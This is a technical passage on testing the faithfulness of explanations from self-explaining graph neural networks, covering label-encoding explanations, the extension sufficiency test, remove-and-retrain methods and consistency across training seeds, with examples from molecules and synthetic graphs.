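An extended version of the theorem compares codes with correct explanations. In a molecule of 20 atoms, selecting a three-atom nitro group adds $3\lambda/20$ to SMGNN's loss, whereas selecting a single carbon as a code adds $\lambda/20$. Both can give perfect predictions, so the total loss is lower for the carbon. Selecting only the group's nitrogen would also add $\lambda/20$, so the loss doesn't favor it over an unrelated carbon, even though the nitrogen would help a chemist more.

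The meaning of a code is also arbitrary. A second network could highlight hydrogen for "mutagenic" and carbon for "harmless" and have exactly the same loss, so a highlighted carbon would accompany opposite predictions in the two networks.

The theorem proves only that such solutions exist and that nothing scores better. Whether training finds them is a question for experiments.

### Red, blue, green and violet

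Azzolin and colleagues built a synthetic task, RBGV, in which a code is easy to recognise. Each graph consists of red and blue nodes connected at random, plus one green and one violet node that are connected to nothing. The label is positive if there are more blue nodes than red ones, and negative otherwise, so a tie is negative. The green and violet nodes form an anchor set. A network can solve the task perfectly as follows:

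- The extractor counts the colours. It selects the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue ones, and the violet node if there are more blue ones.
- The classifier outputs a probability of 0 for the positive label if it receives the green node, 1 if it receives the violet node, and 0.5 if it receives anything else.

For a graph with 6 red and 4 blue nodes, the extractor selects the green node and the network correctly predicts "negative". The explanation suggests that the green node is the reason, although only the red and blue nodes determine the label. The table shows what happens when an evaluator alters the graph.

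| Input | Red | Blue | Node selected | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | 6 | 4 | green | negative |
| Green node only (Fid−) | 0 | 0 | green | negative |
| Everything except the green node (Fid+) | 6 | 4 | green is missing | undecided (0.5) |
| Green, violet, 2 red and 3 blue nodes | 2 | 3 | violet | positive |

The explanation passes both fidelity tests. It seems sufficient because a graph with no red or blue nodes counts as a tie, so the green node alone still gives "negative". It is also necessary, because the classifier can't decide without the green node. The same would be true of any code, so Azzolin and colleagues consider tests of necessity unsuitable for finding this failure. They also point out that no smaller part of the graph yields the same label as the whole, so even a minimal explanation of this kind can be degenerate.

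Other tests of sufficiency also miss the problem. Deleting edges doesn't change the prediction, because the network only counts nodes. Swapping the complement doesn't change it either, because the evaluators took the new complement from a graph with the same label, which also has at least as many red nodes as blue ones.

The problem appears only in the last row of the table, where the green node is still there but the prediction has changed because other nodes are missing.

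In these experiments, each layer of the network also combined information from all the nodes at once, so an isolated green node's vector could reflect the number of red and blue nodes. If an extractor passes messages only along bonds, an atom's vector can't reflect distant atoms in this way. Any code the extractor used would probably have to rely on atoms near the real evidence, which would make the explanation less misleading.

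### The extension sufficiency test

The last row is an example of the extension sufficiency test, or EST, which Azzolin and colleagues propose for detecting degenerate explanations. The evaluator keeps the explanation $E$, deletes various parts of the complement, and records the largest change in the prediction:

$$\text{EST}(E, G) = \max_{E \,\subseteq\, G' \,\subseteq\, G} d\big(g(e(G)),\ g(e(G'))\big)$$

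Here $d$ measures the difference between two predictions, and $G'$ is any subgraph of $G$ that contains the whole explanation. EST takes the largest change instead of the average, so a single alteration can reveal a flawed explanation even if all the others change nothing.

An evaluator who tried every possible $G'$ would accept an explanation only if no deletion outside it could change the prediction. For the graph with 6 red and 4 blue nodes, an acceptable explanation would need at least four red nodes, because the four blue nodes could then do no more than tie. But there are far too many possible graphs to try them all, so the evaluator samples them:

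1. Keep the explanation, and keep each other node with a probability of one half.
2. Among the remaining edges, keep those in the explanation and keep each other edge with a probability of one half.
3. Run the whole network, including the extractor, on the result.
4. Repeat, 50 times in these experiments, and take the largest change.

In the example, there are 1,024 ways to keep or delete the ten red and blue nodes, and 176 of them leave more blue nodes than red ones. Each sample therefore has about a 17 percent chance of exposing the code. (If the violet node happens to be missing, the output is 0.5, which the evaluators also count as a change.) The chance is much lower when one colour has a large majority:

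| Red | Blue | One sample exposes the code | At least one of 50 samples does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 17% | over 99.9% |
| 60 | 40 | 1.8% | 59% |
| 70 | 30 | 0.0016% | 0.08% |

The test's power therefore depends heavily on the number of samples. Sampling can even miss an explanation that merely encodes the answer when Fid− would reject it. In a graph with 30 red and 70 blue nodes, the explanation is the violet node. That node alone gives a tie, so the prediction changes to "negative" and Fid− rejects the explanation. The definition of EST allows the violet node alone as a sample, but the 50 samples will almost certainly not include it. An evaluator could fix this with little extra computation by always adding the bare explanation to the samples.

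### Testing the tests

Developers can make a self-explaining network give false explanations of their choosing, even plausible ones, with little loss of accuracy. Azzolin and colleagues used such networks to benchmark tests of explanations. The networks' explanations highlighted only nodes that were uninformative about the label, such as background pixels, punctuation marks, or carbon and hydrogen atoms, so a good test should reject nearly all of these explanations.

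A sufficiency test rejected an explanation if any allowed change altered the predicted label, and a necessity test rejected it if any allowed change left the label unchanged. To check for false alarms, Azzolin and colleagues also trained networks whose explanations contained everything needed for the prediction. A sufficiency test should reject almost none of these explanations, which for RBGV were all the red nodes in negative graphs and all the blue nodes in positive ones.

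The table gives the percentage of explanations rejected, as a range across GSAT, SMGNN and DIR. The molecules come from the Mutagenicity dataset, and the digits are images converted into graphs of small patches.

| Dataset | Explanations | Fid+ | Fid− | RFid− | Complement swap | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | false | 4–5 | 21–70 | 70–75 | 99 | 94–97 |
| RBGV | false | 15–27 | 12–32 | 0–11 | 0–3 | 48–49 |
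| RBGV | sufficient | – | 1 | 0–1 | 76–93 | 1 |
| Digits | false | 38–58 | 65–93 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Digits | sufficient | – | 1–22 | 1–15 | 35–86 | 1–7 |
| Sentences | false | 9–44 | 8–51 | 4–14 | 7–14 | 49–62 |

Fid+ did worst on the molecules, where it accepted about 95 percent of the false explanations. This is expected, because removing a code takes away the classifier's only signal and so changes the prediction. Fid− did better but was erratic. For GSAT on the molecules, it rejected an average of 21 percent of the false explanations, with a spread of 21 points across five runs.

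On RBGV, complement swapping accepted nearly all the false explanations and rejected most of the sufficient ones. Both results follow from how the test works. Suppose a graph has 6 red and 4 blue nodes, and the explanation is all 6 red nodes. If the evaluator joins them to the complement of a graph with 40 red and 30 blue nodes, this adds 30 blue nodes but no red ones, because the red ones belonged to the other graph's explanation. Blue now has a majority, so the test rejects a good explanation. Complement swapping appears to be the best test for molecules, but its 99 percent there may mean only that it rejects almost everything.

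Counterfactual fidelity, the measure that Chen and colleagues used to support GMT, has a similar weakness. It rejected 93 percent of the sufficient explanations for two of the three networks on the digits, but only 5 percent of SMGNN's false explanations on RBGV.

EST is the only test in the comparison that rejected many false explanations on every dataset but few sufficient ones in the checks. It still missed about half of the false explanations on RBGV. In one experiment with GSAT, a larger budget raised the share it rejected to about 65 percent, while the other tests levelled off at about 17 percent or didn't improve. A separate set of explanations correctly highlighted the digit but omitted coloured patches that the network also relied on. EST caught about half of these, and RFid− caught between 0 and 16 percent.

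The weak point for chemists is that nobody ran the false-alarm check on molecules, because it requires knowing exactly what is sufficient. EST's alterations are drastic. A bond between two atoms outside the explanation survives only if both atoms and then the bond itself survive, which happens one time in eight. If 24 bonds lie outside the explanation, about three are left, and the network has never received anything like the resulting debris during training. Taking the largest change makes matters worse. If a network gave an erratic answer for 5 percent of such fragments, independently of one another, the chance of at least one among 50 would be

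$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

and the test would reject 92 percent of explanations however good they were. Azzolin and colleagues accept the risk of false alarms because they consider it safer to reject a faithful explanation than to accept a misleading one. That is reasonable for an audit, but it makes a high rejection rate on molecules hard to interpret.

### What ordinary training produces

Azzolin and colleagues also trained networks in the ordinary way, with settings chosen to encourage small explanations, and applied EST to the results. The last column describes explanations they inspected from individual runs.

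| Dataset | Network | Accuracy (%) | Rejected by EST (%) | What the explanations highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6 ± 3.0 | 64.5 ± 7.7 | single atoms, such as carbon and nitrogen |
| Molecules | SMGNN | 77.9 ± 2.4 | 75.2 ± 9.9 | single atoms, such as carbon and hydrogen |
| RBGV | GSAT | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 59.3 ± 9.4 | one red or one blue node |
| RBGV | DIR | 98.0 ± 0.3 | 70.2 ± 18.8 | the violet node, or one blue node |
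| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9 ± 0.0 | 86.8 ± 20.4 | green and violet nodes, or nothing |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7 ± 0.4 | 2.4 ± 2.0 | the digit and some background |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8 ± 8.0 | 99.5 ± 0.8 | background |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0 ± 0.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | everything |
| Sentences | DIR | 82.5 ± 0.9 | 49.5 ± 10.1 | punctuation and common words |
| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0 ± 0.6 | 4.3 ± 1.0 | emotional words |

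RBGV provides the clearest evidence that codes can arise unintentionally. In one run, SMGNN highlighted the green and violet nodes in negative graphs and nothing in positive ones, so even an empty explanation served as a signal. DIR, which the theorem doesn't cover, highlighted the violet node for one label and a single blue node for the other. Although it had to keep just 1 percent of the nodes, its accuracy was only about two points lower than when it kept half. Fid− rejected none of the explanations in either run (for SMGNN, the evaluators counted only the negative graphs).

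GSAT's explanations on RBGV are a milder case. They usually consisted of one red node for a negative graph and one blue node for a positive one. The colour gives a reader a hint of the rule, but the explanation doesn't show that the network has to compare two counts. In the run the researchers inspected, EST rejected 58.7 percent of these explanations and Fid− rejected 0.9 percent.

Other networks avoided the problem. GSAT highlighted the digits themselves, and SMGNN highlighted words that express emotion. GSAT's result on the sentences was perfect because it gave every word a score close to 1, which made the whole sentence the explanation. When nothing lies outside the explanation, $G'$ can only be $G$ itself and EST is always zero. The test can't detect superfluous atoms, so a low rejection rate is informative only if the explanations are also small.

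The strength of the size penalty seems to matter. SMGNN's penalties were 100 times as large as in the researchers' usual settings for the molecules and digits, but unchanged for the sentences, where its explanations looked sensible. When Tai and colleagues trained SMGNN on BA-2Motifs, a strong penalty also reduced its accuracy, which fell from between 95 and 97 percent to 81 percent at the strongest setting. Even the bonds in the correct shape lost their stable scores. A perfect code would have satisfied the penalty without any loss of accuracy, so training evidently doesn't always find one. But a stronger penalty can't explain GSAT's result on molecules, because GSAT kept its usual settings there.

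It is less clear that the explanations for the molecules are codes. Azzolin and colleagues note that carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen atoms are uninformative on their own, but admit that these explanations are hard to judge by eye because nobody fully knows what determines the label. A highlighted nitrogen might be part of a nitro or amino group, which would make the explanation incomplete but not arbitrary.

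The researchers also observed that SMGNN sometimes gave the same explanation for molecules of different classes. If the network predicted different labels for those molecules, the highlighted atoms can't have encoded the label, because the explanation was the same for each label. Information must then have reached the classifier another way, and soft scores are an obvious candidate. SMGNN's scores on this dataset sometimes all fell below the threshold, so the researchers rescaled them within each molecule before deciding which atoms to highlight, but the classifier received the original scores.

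A rejection by EST shows that something outside the explanation can change the prediction, but not whether the cause is a code, a leak, an incomplete explanation or the network's erratic response to a damaged molecule. EST's rejection rates of 64.5 and 75.2 percent are good reason to distrust these explanations, and Fid− also rejected 51 and 62 percent of them. But these rates don't measure how often the networks used a code. Testing random atoms from the same molecules, as Christiansen and colleagues did for fidelity, would at least show how much of the rejection rate comes from the damage alone.

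### Making codes harder to use

Yu and colleagues also proposed a remedy. They added a third network, trained to predict the label from the complement, and trained the extractor to make those predictions fail. An extractor that selects a code leaves all the real evidence in the complement, so the third network can predict the label and training penalizes the extractor. On the beer reviews, this lowered the accuracy of predictions based on the unselected words from 85.8 to 73.6 percent, while the main classifier's accuracy fell only from 87.0 to 85.3 percent.

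For a molecule with two nitro groups, such training would favour highlighting both, which corrects a known fault of the size penalty. Azzolin and colleagues object that it also encourages the extractor to include anything merely correlated with the label, which makes explanations larger and less clear. They add that DIR still produced codes, although its training has a similar element. Another proposal is to have the extractor and classifier share one network. GSAT already does this, but its explanations on RBGV still concealed the comparison of red and blue nodes.

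Jethani and colleagues developed a test, EVAL-X, that uses a separate evaluator trained to predict labels from random selections of features. Random selections contain no code for the label, so the evaluator never learns to read one and should fail to identify a digit from L2X's single pixel. Azzolin and colleagues argue that the test is impractical for some graph tasks because randomly deleting nodes can change the correct label. If a graph with six red and four blue nodes loses three red ones, blue has the majority, but the evaluator is still trained to label the graph negative. In an image, a special value can mark a pixel as hidden, but a deleted node has no such marker, so the evaluator can't distinguish a graph with missing nodes from one that never had them.

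## What does retraining after removal add?

A removal test runs a trained network on molecules with some atoms removed. If the prediction changes, the cause may be the missing atoms or just the network's unfamiliarity with such inputs. Retraining can distinguish these causes. The evaluator removes the highlighted part of every molecule in the dataset, trains a new network on what is left, and tests it on molecules altered in the same way. The new network was trained only on incomplete molecules, so if it still predicts badly, the missing parts probably held information needed for the prediction.

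### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced this test for images and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". To score an explanation method, they proceeded as follows:

1. Train a network on the original images.
2. Use the method to rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance.
3. Replace the top 10 percent of pixels in each image with an average colour.
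4. Train five new networks from random starting values on the altered training images, and average their accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the pixels.

The better the ranking, the faster accuracy should fall. Random rankings serve as a baseline.

The random baseline shows most clearly why retraining is needed. The original network correctly labelled 76.7 percent of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. Its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent when a random 90 percent of the pixels were replaced, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.5 percent. More than four fifths of the drop therefore came from unfamiliar inputs rather than lost information.

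Hooker and colleagues also checked the test on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label. They ranked the useless inputs first, which is the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

On real images, three common explanation methods did no better than random rankings, and usually worse. One of them was integrated gradients, the post-hoc explainer that McCloskey and colleagues used on molecules. Two methods that combine 15 noisy versions of an explanation did much better. The study required training about 2,700 networks.

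### The same test on graphs

*GInX-Eval*, by Amara, El-Assady and Ying, adapts the test to graph networks. The evaluator ranks the edges of every graph, deletes the top 10 percent and continues training the original network on the altered graphs, then does the same for 20 percent, 30 percent and so on. Unlike in ROAR, the network keeps its old weights as a starting point. This further training can last as long as the original training did, though, so the network has ample opportunity to learn new cues. The GInX score is the share of altered test graphs that it then gets wrong:

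$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{accuracy after deleting the top share } t \text{ of edges}$$

A second score, EdgeRank, rewards explanations that put the most informative edges first:

$$\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t = 0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,0.8} (1-t)\,\big(\text{GInX}(t+0.1) - \text{GInX}(t)\big)$$

If accuracy drops by 30 points when the first 10 percent of edges are removed, the drop adds 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 to the score. The same drop between 80 and 90 percent removal adds only 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

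Amara and colleagues used two ordinary graph networks, GIN and GAT, and six datasets:

| Dataset | Graphs | Accuracy of GIN before deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs (synthetic) | 1,000 | 98.8 |
| BA-HouseGrid (synthetic) | 2,000 | 100.0 |
| Mutagenicity data | 2,951 | 90.7 |
| Benzene | 12,000 | 99.9 |
| BBBP | 2,039 | 83.5 |
| Images of the digits 0 and 1 | 14,780 | 99.5 |

They tested twelve explainers. Seven of them, including integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, Occlusion and GNNExplainer, work on one graph at a time. The other five, including PGExplainer, RCExplainer and GSAT, learn from the whole dataset. The baselines were random scores, the correct explanation, and the correct explanation inverted so that the irrelevant edges came first.

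The inverted marks showed that the extra training worked. On BA-HouseGrid, where the label depends on whether houses or grids are attached to a random graph, deleting irrelevant edges made the original network less accurate, but not the one given extra training.

On the real molecules, accuracy was hard to reduce. With a random half of the edges gone, the network still got 85 percent of the mutagenicity labels right. The largest drop on any real dataset was about 30 points, on Benzene, which left accuracy at about 70 percent, compared with 50 for guessing. So even badly damaged molecules held some information about whether they had contained a benzene ring.

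Deleting edges at random removed more information than deleting the edges chosen by Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, Occlusion, RCExplainer or PGExplainer. GSAT and several other explainers did about as well as both the random scores and the correct marks. But on every dataset with marks except Benzene, random deletion lowered accuracy about as much as deleting the marked edges. A test that can barely distinguish correct explanations from random ones can't show that GSAT, or any other explainer, is good. Amara and colleagues suggest that informative edges are strongly correlated, so losing a few of them at random causes most of the drop in accuracy.

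GSAT is the only self-explaining design among the twelve, and the test used it as an outside explainer. Its scores determined which edges to delete, but GIN or GAT received the altered graphs. The results therefore don't show whether GSAT's own classifier relies on the edges GSAT highlights.

The measured drop in accuracy also depends on how the evaluator removes an edge. When Amara and colleagues set edge weights to zero rather than deleting the edges, accuracy typically fell by about a hundredth instead of a tenth. In their version of GIN, a message is the neighbour's vector plus a term that depends on the edge's weight, so the neighbour's vector still gets through when the weight is zero.

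### Removing the explanation or keeping only the explanation

An evaluator can also work in the other direction, by keeping only the explanation and training a new network on that. Each direction has two possible outcomes:

| New network trained on | If accuracy falls | If accuracy holds |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the explanation | The explanation held information that the rest lacks | The explanation was irrelevant, the rest duplicates it, or the deletions reveal the label |
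| Only the explanation | The explanation omits useful information | The explanation holds enough information, or the choice of atoms encodes the label |

A drop in accuracy after retraining is more informative than no drop. Suppose the original network gets 90 percent of molecules right, but no network can exceed 70 percent without the highlighted atoms. The original must then have used those atoms for at least some molecules, because the rest of the molecule doesn't hold enough information for 90 percent. This argument assumes that the new network learns nearly everything it can from the altered data. That is uncertain for molecules, because deleting a bond also stops messages from crossing it. Comparing the result with random deletions of the same size helps to allow for such damage.

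Hooker and colleagues also tested image models retrained on only the pixels each method ranked highest, and all the methods scored within a narrow range. This isn't surprising, because a model can reach 63.5 percent accuracy with a random tenth of the pixels.

*Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?* (Jiang, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a keep-only test on graphs of publications and films instead of molecules. The explanations come from a post-hoc method that ranks nodes by how strongly they affect the prediction error. The test compares the original network on whole graphs, the same network on the highlighted nodes alone, and a new network trained on those nodes. In one case, with publications, the new network stayed close to the original accuracy even when most nodes were missing. In another, with films, the original network did clearly worse on the highlighted nodes, while the new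 one recovered the loss and sometimes exceeded the original's accuracy on whole graphs.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the explanation had filtered out noise. If so, the explanation is useful for prediction, but a new network that outperforms the original must be doing something different, so its success is weak evidence about how the original worked. The comparison also didn't include randomly chosen nodes, which might have done well too.

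Retraining remains uncommon in work on self-explaining graph networks. Azzolin and colleagues listed ten existing faithfulness measures in 2026, and none involves training a new network.

### Information in the data or information the network uses

The main objection to retraining is that it measures what a network could learn from the remaining data, whereas an explanation should show what a particular network used. The two differ whenever a molecule contains the same evidence twice, because a retrained network can learn from the copy that remains.

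Imagine a dataset in which every molecule is a benzene ring with two groups attached. The mutagenic half have a nitro group and a bromine, and the harmless half have a methyl group and a chlorine. Either group is enough to identify the label. The network under test looks only for a nitro group, and answers "harmless" if it finds none. A faithful explanation therefore highlights the nitro group, or the methyl group in its place. An unfaithful one highlights the bromine or chlorine, which the network ignores. If missing atoms cause no other trouble, the accuracies in percent are as follows:

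| Highlighted part | Same network, part removed | New network, part removed | New network, only this part kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro or methyl | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Bromine or chlorine | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Both groups | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Benzene ring | 100 | 100 | 50 |

Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it replaces the network that the explanation was about. When the nitro group is missing, the new network learns to use bromine, and when bromine is missing, it learns to use the nitro group. The faithful and unfaithful explanations therefore have identical scores in both directions. Removal without retraining distinguishes the two explanations.

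Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the original one and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the evidence is gone. They recommend testing many levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy. In this example, accuracy would drop once both groups were gone. That would show that the groups carry the same information, but not which one the original network used.

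Other researchers have made the same point. *GANMEX* (2020) says that ROAR indicates whether a method finds a dataset's key features more than it measures a particular model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that processing an explanation without using the model or the data can often improve its ROAR score. Such processing can't add information about the model, so a better score doesn't prove that the explanation describes the model better. The paper attributes the effect to a bias in ROAR toward blurry explanations.

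The results for integrated gradients suggest that relying on retraining alone is risky. The method did no better than random in the retraining tests on images and graphs. Yet when McCloskey and colleagues edited atoms that it had unexpectedly highlighted, some predictions fell sharply, so it had found cues that their networks used. They chose those molecules by hand, so the method may still be poor on average. But a retraining test can't detect cues that a network uses if the data duplicate them elsewhere.

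### When the deletions reveal the label

A second objection is that removing something can leave a trace. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation highlights the object. Once the evaluator blanks out the object, a new network can learn to use the position of the blank area instead. Its accuracy stays high, so the good explanation gets a poor score.

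Rong and colleagues express this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C$ be the label, $M$ the pattern of removed inputs, and $x'$ the altered input. Then

$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{what the new network can learn}} = \underbrace{I(C;x' \mid M)}_{\text{from what remains}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{from the pattern}} - \underbrace{I(C;M \mid x')}_{\text{from the pattern, but hidden}}$$

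The last term is the information in the pattern that the altered input doesn't reveal. If left and right are equally likely, the label carries one bit. With the object removed, the remaining pixels add nothing, the pattern supplies the full bit, and the visible blank area reveals the whole pattern. The total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy.

To see how much this matters, they trained a network on the patterns alone, without any pixel values, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For one explanation method, accuracy reached almost 80 percent, compared with 85 percent for complete images. Much of what ROAR measures could therefore come from the shape of the gaps.

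Deletions can leave traces in molecules too. Suppose an evaluator deletes the two oxygens of a nitro group but leaves the nitrogen, whose features include its original number of neighbours. The nitrogen now has one neighbour, but its recorded count is still three. A new network could learn that this mismatch indicates a nitro group, and its accuracy would hold even though the explanation was correct.

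Rong and colleagues propose ROAD, which makes gaps harder to spot by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. They compared how eight explanation methods ranked when the most important pixels were removed first and when the least important were. With retraining, the rank correlation between the two orders rose from −0.01 to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders, so they dropped retraining and cut computing time by about 99 percent.

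Researchers still use ROAD for images, as in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), although Song and colleagues found the preference for blurry explanations with ROAD too. The method has no obvious counterpart for molecules. It fills in a removed pixel by averaging its neighbours, which tend to have similar colours, but averaging a carbon and an oxygen doesn't produce an atom.

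### A code under both tests

Retraining is most troublesome when the extractor encodes the label in its choice of node. Jethani and colleagues warned in 2021 that ROAR can learn this code. The consequences for both directions follow from the definitions alone.

In the code described earlier, a carbon atom stands for molecules that have a nitro group, and a hydrogen atom stands for the rest. Suppose that the nitro group alone decides the label and that the extractor always detects it.

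When only the explanation is kept, every mutagenic molecule becomes a single carbon atom and every harmless one a single hydrogen atom. A new network trained on these atoms learns that carbon means "mutagenic" and reaches 100 percent accuracy on both training and test molecules, so the explanation passes the test. Adding a random baseline makes the problem worse, because a single randomly chosen atom is a poor predictor of the label and the code looks good by comparison.

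**Removing the explanation.** Each molecule loses one carbon or hydrogen atom, and the nitro groups remain intact. A new network learns to look for them and again reaches 100 percent. Since nothing was lost, the test counts against the explanation. (In the red, blue, green and violet graphs, the absence of the green or violet node would also reveal the label.)

The removal test correctly rejects the explanation here, but it would also reject the faithful explanation in the two-group example. Both explanations score 100 percent in both directions, so even together the tests can't distinguish a code from duplicated evidence.

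L2X's single-pixel explanations of handwritten digits provide an experimental parallel. Its classifier had trained on the selected pixels, much as in a keep-only test, so it could learn the code. EVAL-X, which trains on random selections, did little better on the same pixels than guessing among ten digits. Jethani and colleagues ran this comparison for four methods:

| Method | Accuracy of its own classifier (%) | Accuracy of EVAL-X on its selections (%) |
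|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

The first three methods train the extractor and classifier together. REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues designed, trains its classifier only on random selections, so the classifier can't learn the extractor's code. When two radiologists ranked the four methods' explanations of chest X-rays, REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best. On graphs, REAL-X would face the same difficulty as EVAL-X, because random deletions can change the correct label.

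### Using retraining on a self-explaining network

For models with built-in feature selection, Hooker and colleagues add the precaution of hiding the inputs that the model is known to ignore before retraining, so that the new network can't start using them. In a self-explaining network with hard scores, the classifier ignores the complement. But hiding the complement and then removing the explanation would leave the new network no input, and accuracy would collapse regardless of what the extractor had highlighted. The extractor also reads the whole molecule, so the network as a whole may not ignore any of it.

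Keep-only retraining is more promising as a test for leaks. If a classifier receives only the explanation, a new classifier trained on the same explanations should do about as well. Suppose a GSAT network is 85 percent accurate, and a new classifier that receives only the bonds scoring above a threshold reaches 70 percent. If the new classifier has trained properly, the 15-point difference came from something the reader can't see, such as low-scoring bonds or the exact values of the scores.

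Equal accuracy would not rule out a leak, because the replacement classifier may be better than the original. In GMT-sam, the replacement was 13 points more accurate than the classifier trained alongside the extractor, and an improvement of that size could easily hide a leak.

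## Does the network give the same explanation twice?

Training the same self-explaining network twice on the same molecules may produce two networks that predict equally well but highlight different bonds. A single network may also highlight different bonds when it receives its own explanation as input. An evaluator can check for both changes on any dataset, because neither check requires atoms to be marked in advance as important.

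### Training again from another seed

For their 2025 study, Tai and colleagues trained ten networks of each design, changing only the seed for the random starting values. They measured how much the networks' explanations disagreed using structural Hamming distance (SHD), which counts the bonds on which two explanations differ. If one network highlights bonds 1, 2 and 3 and another highlights bonds 1, 2 and 5, the SHD is 2 because they differ on bonds 3 and 5.

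Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used the same measure in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*. The SHD figures here come from a machine-written summary of that paper on the website Paper Notes. Most of the summary's other figures match ones the researchers published elsewhere. For GSAT, the SHD was 4.6 on BA-2Motifs, 6.9 on BENZENE and 10.1 on Mutagenicity. For SMGNN, it was 10.4, 16.1 and 12.7 on the same three datasets.

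These networks' explanations differ from one another even where they match the marked atoms well. SMGNN's AUROC on Mutagenicity is 98.1 percent, but ten networks can all rank the nitro group highest and still rank the other atoms differently.

Tai and colleagues attribute the disagreement to redundancy, meaning superfluous bonds in the explanation, which remain because the penalty on explanations is too weak. In a later paper, they say the penalty is weak because graphs differ from one another and because developers choose its strength by accuracy on held-back data. Suppose the penalty lets a network highlight 30 percent of a molecule's bonds, and the label depends on a three-membered ring. In a molecule with 10 bonds, the network can highlight only the ring's three. In one with 40 bonds, it can highlight 12, which is the ring plus nine others. If those nine don't affect accuracy, training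 does little to remove them and the developer has little reason to, so networks trained from different seeds can highlight different extra bonds.

Some disagreement between seeds may be legitimate, though. Two networks can reach the same accuracy by using different evidence. One might rely on a nitro group and the other on a bromine that always accompanies it, and faithful explanations of the two should then differ. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) describes this problem in machine learning generally, where many models fit the same data nearly equally well and an arbitrary choice such as the seed can drastically change the explanation a person receives.

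Some post-hoc explainers also start from random values, so they can give different explanations of the same fixed network from one run to the next. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) reports an average structural Hamming distance (SHD) of 4.78 between repeated runs of GNNExplainer on the molecular dataset Mutag, counting only the six top-scoring edges. These differences can't come from the network using different evidence, because every run explains the same computation.

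### Averaging several networks

The remedy in the 2025 study is to train several networks and average their scores. Suppose five networks give a bond in a nitro group scores of 0.95, 0.93, 0.97, 0.94 and 0.96, and give a superfluous bond scores of 0.90, 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 and 0.30. The first network alone barely separates the two bonds, but their averages are 0.95 and 0.44. The table shows the effect of averaging on SMGNN, with AUROC in percent.

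| Dataset | SHD, single networks | SHD, averaged | AUROC, single networks | AUROC, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 10.4 | 5.0 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| BENZENE | 16.1 | 8.6 | 84.4 | 91.4 |
| Mutagenicity | 12.7 | 6.2 | 98.1 | – |

Averaging alone could explain the drop in SHD. Averaging five independent noisy scores shrinks the noise by a factor of about √5, or 2.2, whatever the scores mean, and here the disagreement shrank by a factor of 1.9 to 2.1. The seven-point gain in AUROC on BENZENE is better evidence that the networks agree about the benzene ring and differ mainly about the rest of the molecule.

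An averaged explanation no longer describes any one network's computation. Suppose three of five networks use only the nitro group, and two use only the bromine. If each gives a score of 1 to the group it uses and 0 to the other, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4. No network uses both groups, but a reader might conclude from the averages that they all do. If only groups scoring above 0.5 are kept, the explanation is the nitro group, which is wrong for two of the five networks. The averages make more sense if the chemist also averages the five predictions, because they then show what share of the networks uses each group.

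Averaging five networks takes about 400 percent more computation, according to Tai and colleagues. Five may still be too few, since plain averaging can require an impractically large number of models, according to the 2023 paper on ensembling. Averaging also rules out tests such as Fid−, which need a single network and its own explanation. Tai, Zhou and colleagues, in *Consensus-Driven Distillation for Trustworthy Explanations in Self-Interpretable GNNs*, address both problems by training one network to reproduce the group's consensus. An evaluator can then test that network, but its agreement with the consensus is no evidence of faithfulness, because it was trained to agree.

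### Feeding the explanation back

An extractor is self-consistent if it returns the same explanation when its input is its own explanation:

$$e(G) = e(e(G))$$

With soft scores, the network first scores the bonds of the whole molecule. It then weights each bond by its score and scores the bonds again in the weighted molecule. The usual measure of inconsistency is the average absolute difference between the two sets of scores.

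Tai and colleagues found in the self-consistency paper that existing designs fail this test, mainly on bonds outside the marked ones. To correct this, they fine-tune the network after ordinary training:

1. Freeze the message-passing layers, which compute the atom vectors.
2. Score each molecule twice, as above, to get the scores $M^{(1)}$ and $M^{(2)}$.
3. Continue training the parts that score the bonds and make the prediction, adding $\lambda\,|M^{(1)} - M^{(2)}|$ to the usual loss, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term.

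For SMGNN on BA-2Motifs, this reduced the difference between the two explanations from 16.87 to 1.84 percent. Their cosine similarity, which compares only the relative sizes of the scores, rose from 99.68 to 99.98 percent, so by that measure the network was nearly consistent from the start.

Networks with different seeds also came to agree with each other more, as the SHD figures show:

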